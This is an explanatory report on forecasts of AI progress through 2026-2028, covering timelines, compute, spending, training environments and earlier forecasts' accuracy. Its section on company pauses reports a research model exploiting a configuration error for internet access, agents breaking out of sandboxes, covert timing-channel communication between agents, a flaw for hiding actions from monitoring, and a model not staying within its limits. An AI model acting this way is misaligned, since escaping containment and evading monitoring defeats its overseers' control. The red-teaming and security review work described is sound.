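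The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic over about the same year. The most important source was METR's heavily redacted assessment. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, less of the acceleration comes from AI improving AI, and the simulation's starting figure is too high.

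In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes his view as an outlier. Most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

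Many other forecasts concern different events. The table includes OpenAI's target and a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. It also includes the median dates from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and from an expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
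| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart largely because their definitions differ. The later one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions, and AI could do all of a company's research even if the company had no such robot. The panel's 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median member gave that an 80% chance, so the answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of that happening by 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating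 progress.

A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, gives a date in between. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the researchers say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Going from 40 hours to 500 hours, the length of a three-month project, takes 3.6 doublings, which would mean one about every five months to get there by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically.

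Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, which could be true even if the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling for years.

### Reinforcement learning's share of the compute

In *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025), Epoch AI argued that the compute used for reinforcement learning could not keep growing so quickly. The first reasoning models used little compute for this stage. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time to turn its base model into R1, about 5% of the roughly 2.7 million hours it had spent pretraining that model. A company can quickly multiply a small amount of compute, but once reinforcement learning takes a large share of all training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

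Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the pretraining budget and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining grows fourfold a year. After ten months, each is about 3.2 times the original pretraining budget. From then on, reinforcement learning has to slow to about fourfold a year or take chips from pretraining.

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI presented a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. In August, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. METR's horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

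METR's trend shows no sign of the slowdown that should have followed in 2026. This may be partly because pretraining started to improve again. In November, OpenAI published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text they were not trained on. The data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's gains in that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and a further one in the next internal model.

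Ord suspects that the shape of this graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on. During the period, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects perplexity. If the graph is right, Epoch AI correctly identified a limit on one source of progress, but another source took over before the limit showed in the trend. Ord's slowdown could still come if pretraining gains run out as well.

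### Chips, power and money

Pretraining gains of this kind need more chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip manufacturing as the main constraints. That leaves a lot of room for growth in 2027.

Money may run short sooner. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029. Developers could continue while spending less, but progress would then depend more on better methods and cheaper chips.

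Training compute grows in bursts, so a flat year would not prove that the limit had arrived. Epoch AI explained in early 2025 that a training run costing $300 million needs a cluster worth $3 billion or more, since the run lasts months and the chips last years. Companies also have a reason to wait between large runs, because better methods will later get more out of the same compute.

### Training environments and tasks without clear answers

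Reinforcement learning for agents also needs a growing supply of training environments. For short tasks, the main constraint is money. If an engineer who costs $120 an hour needs 20 hours to build one environment, 10,000 of them cost $24 million. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

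Time is a bigger problem for long tasks. If each attempt at a month-long job takes an agent 30 hours, a training program that waits for the results can complete only 24 rounds in 30 days. Running many attempts at once helps, but developers still get feedback much more slowly than they do with a mathematics problem. Agents could help by building training environments, but OpenAI's agents succeed at this unaided only 29% of the time.

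Many important tasks have no reliable automatic check. Newsroom America relays *MIT Technology Review*'s view that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. The AI Futures Project's earliest date, February 2027, depends on the answer. In the median run of its filtered simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, but staff at OpenAI and METR still found models' judgement weak in November. If the simulation's starting level of taste is too high, the February date is too early. The group's simpler extrapolation assumes less about current taste and reaches the same milestone five to seven months later.

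### Pauses by the companies

The first large pause came in August, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might cross the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources into safety work. OpenAI later reported that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, partly because existing staff moved from other work.

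On 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it paused training of its most capable models again. It then told teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in processor timing, without any network connection.

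OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its frontier models now train without internet access and practise searching on stored copies of web pages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

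OpenAI also held back a finished model. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. By early December, OpenAI was training again, while Anthropic was still waiting until January to start pretraining its next model.

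These pauses have been short compared with the trend's doubling time of 3.6 months. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day stops total 25 days, less than a quarter of that time. Some research also continued in August. Anthropic's six-week delay is about two fifths of the doubling time.

A much larger effect would require the leading companies to slow down together and to be able to check one another. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a shared measure, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, hopes the field can agree on common limits. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks a limit based on perplexity would be better than one based on compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But perplexity measures only pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.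 Companies also use different training data and tokenizers, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on benchmarks and too low on agents. Its early-2025 article gave a median forecast of 90% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score at the end of the year was about 81%. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 75% and the best score was about 40%. Faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified caused part of the shortfall there. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty checks in at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

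The reasoning behind the forecast was also partly wrong. The article assumed that methods became twice as efficient every five months, so a tenfold increase in training compute was worth about 17 months of better methods. It added another ten months of improvement in methods and concluded that 2025 would bring more than two years' worth of progress. But OpenAI's large improvement in pretraining seems to have come in 2026.

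The article expected that AI would probably still lack "meaningful agency" and coherence over long contexts after another two years of progress. It doubted that AI could write a compiler for a language as complex as Rust by the end of 2025. That doubt was probably justified, but early in 2026 Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler for C, a simpler language, and in May other agents ported Bun in 11 days.

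A prediction of stagnation did worse. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis argued that language models only extended a stock of memorised patterns and that software agents broke down once a program became complex. He expected reinforcement learning to make them reliable in fixed settings, but did not expect those gains to carry over to work that is hard to check, and he ruled out "autonomous 10x engineers". The Bun port contradicts his account of software agents, although it had unusually good tests. His doubt about work that is hard to check has held up better. He also allowed that the rest of his forecast might fail if AI solved mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier is a step towards that.

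AI 2027 erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In a February 2026 post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded its predictions for that year and found that measured progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says AI 2027's authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

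Forecasts for 2026 mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40, but by March she expected more than 100. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right, Cotra's January median was too low and her March forecast too high. But extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, at 3.6 months per doubling, gives about 80 hours in December, so her March forecast may still turn out to be closer.

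The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts for full automation of coding both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put this milestone three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. It also began to use other measures alongside time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon full automation of coding would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

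Less than three months later, METR's report challenged the assumption about research speed that had led the group to push back its dates. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that forecasters should have expected this, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But a forecast that shifts by three years after one report could shift back if the next report finds a smaller speedup.
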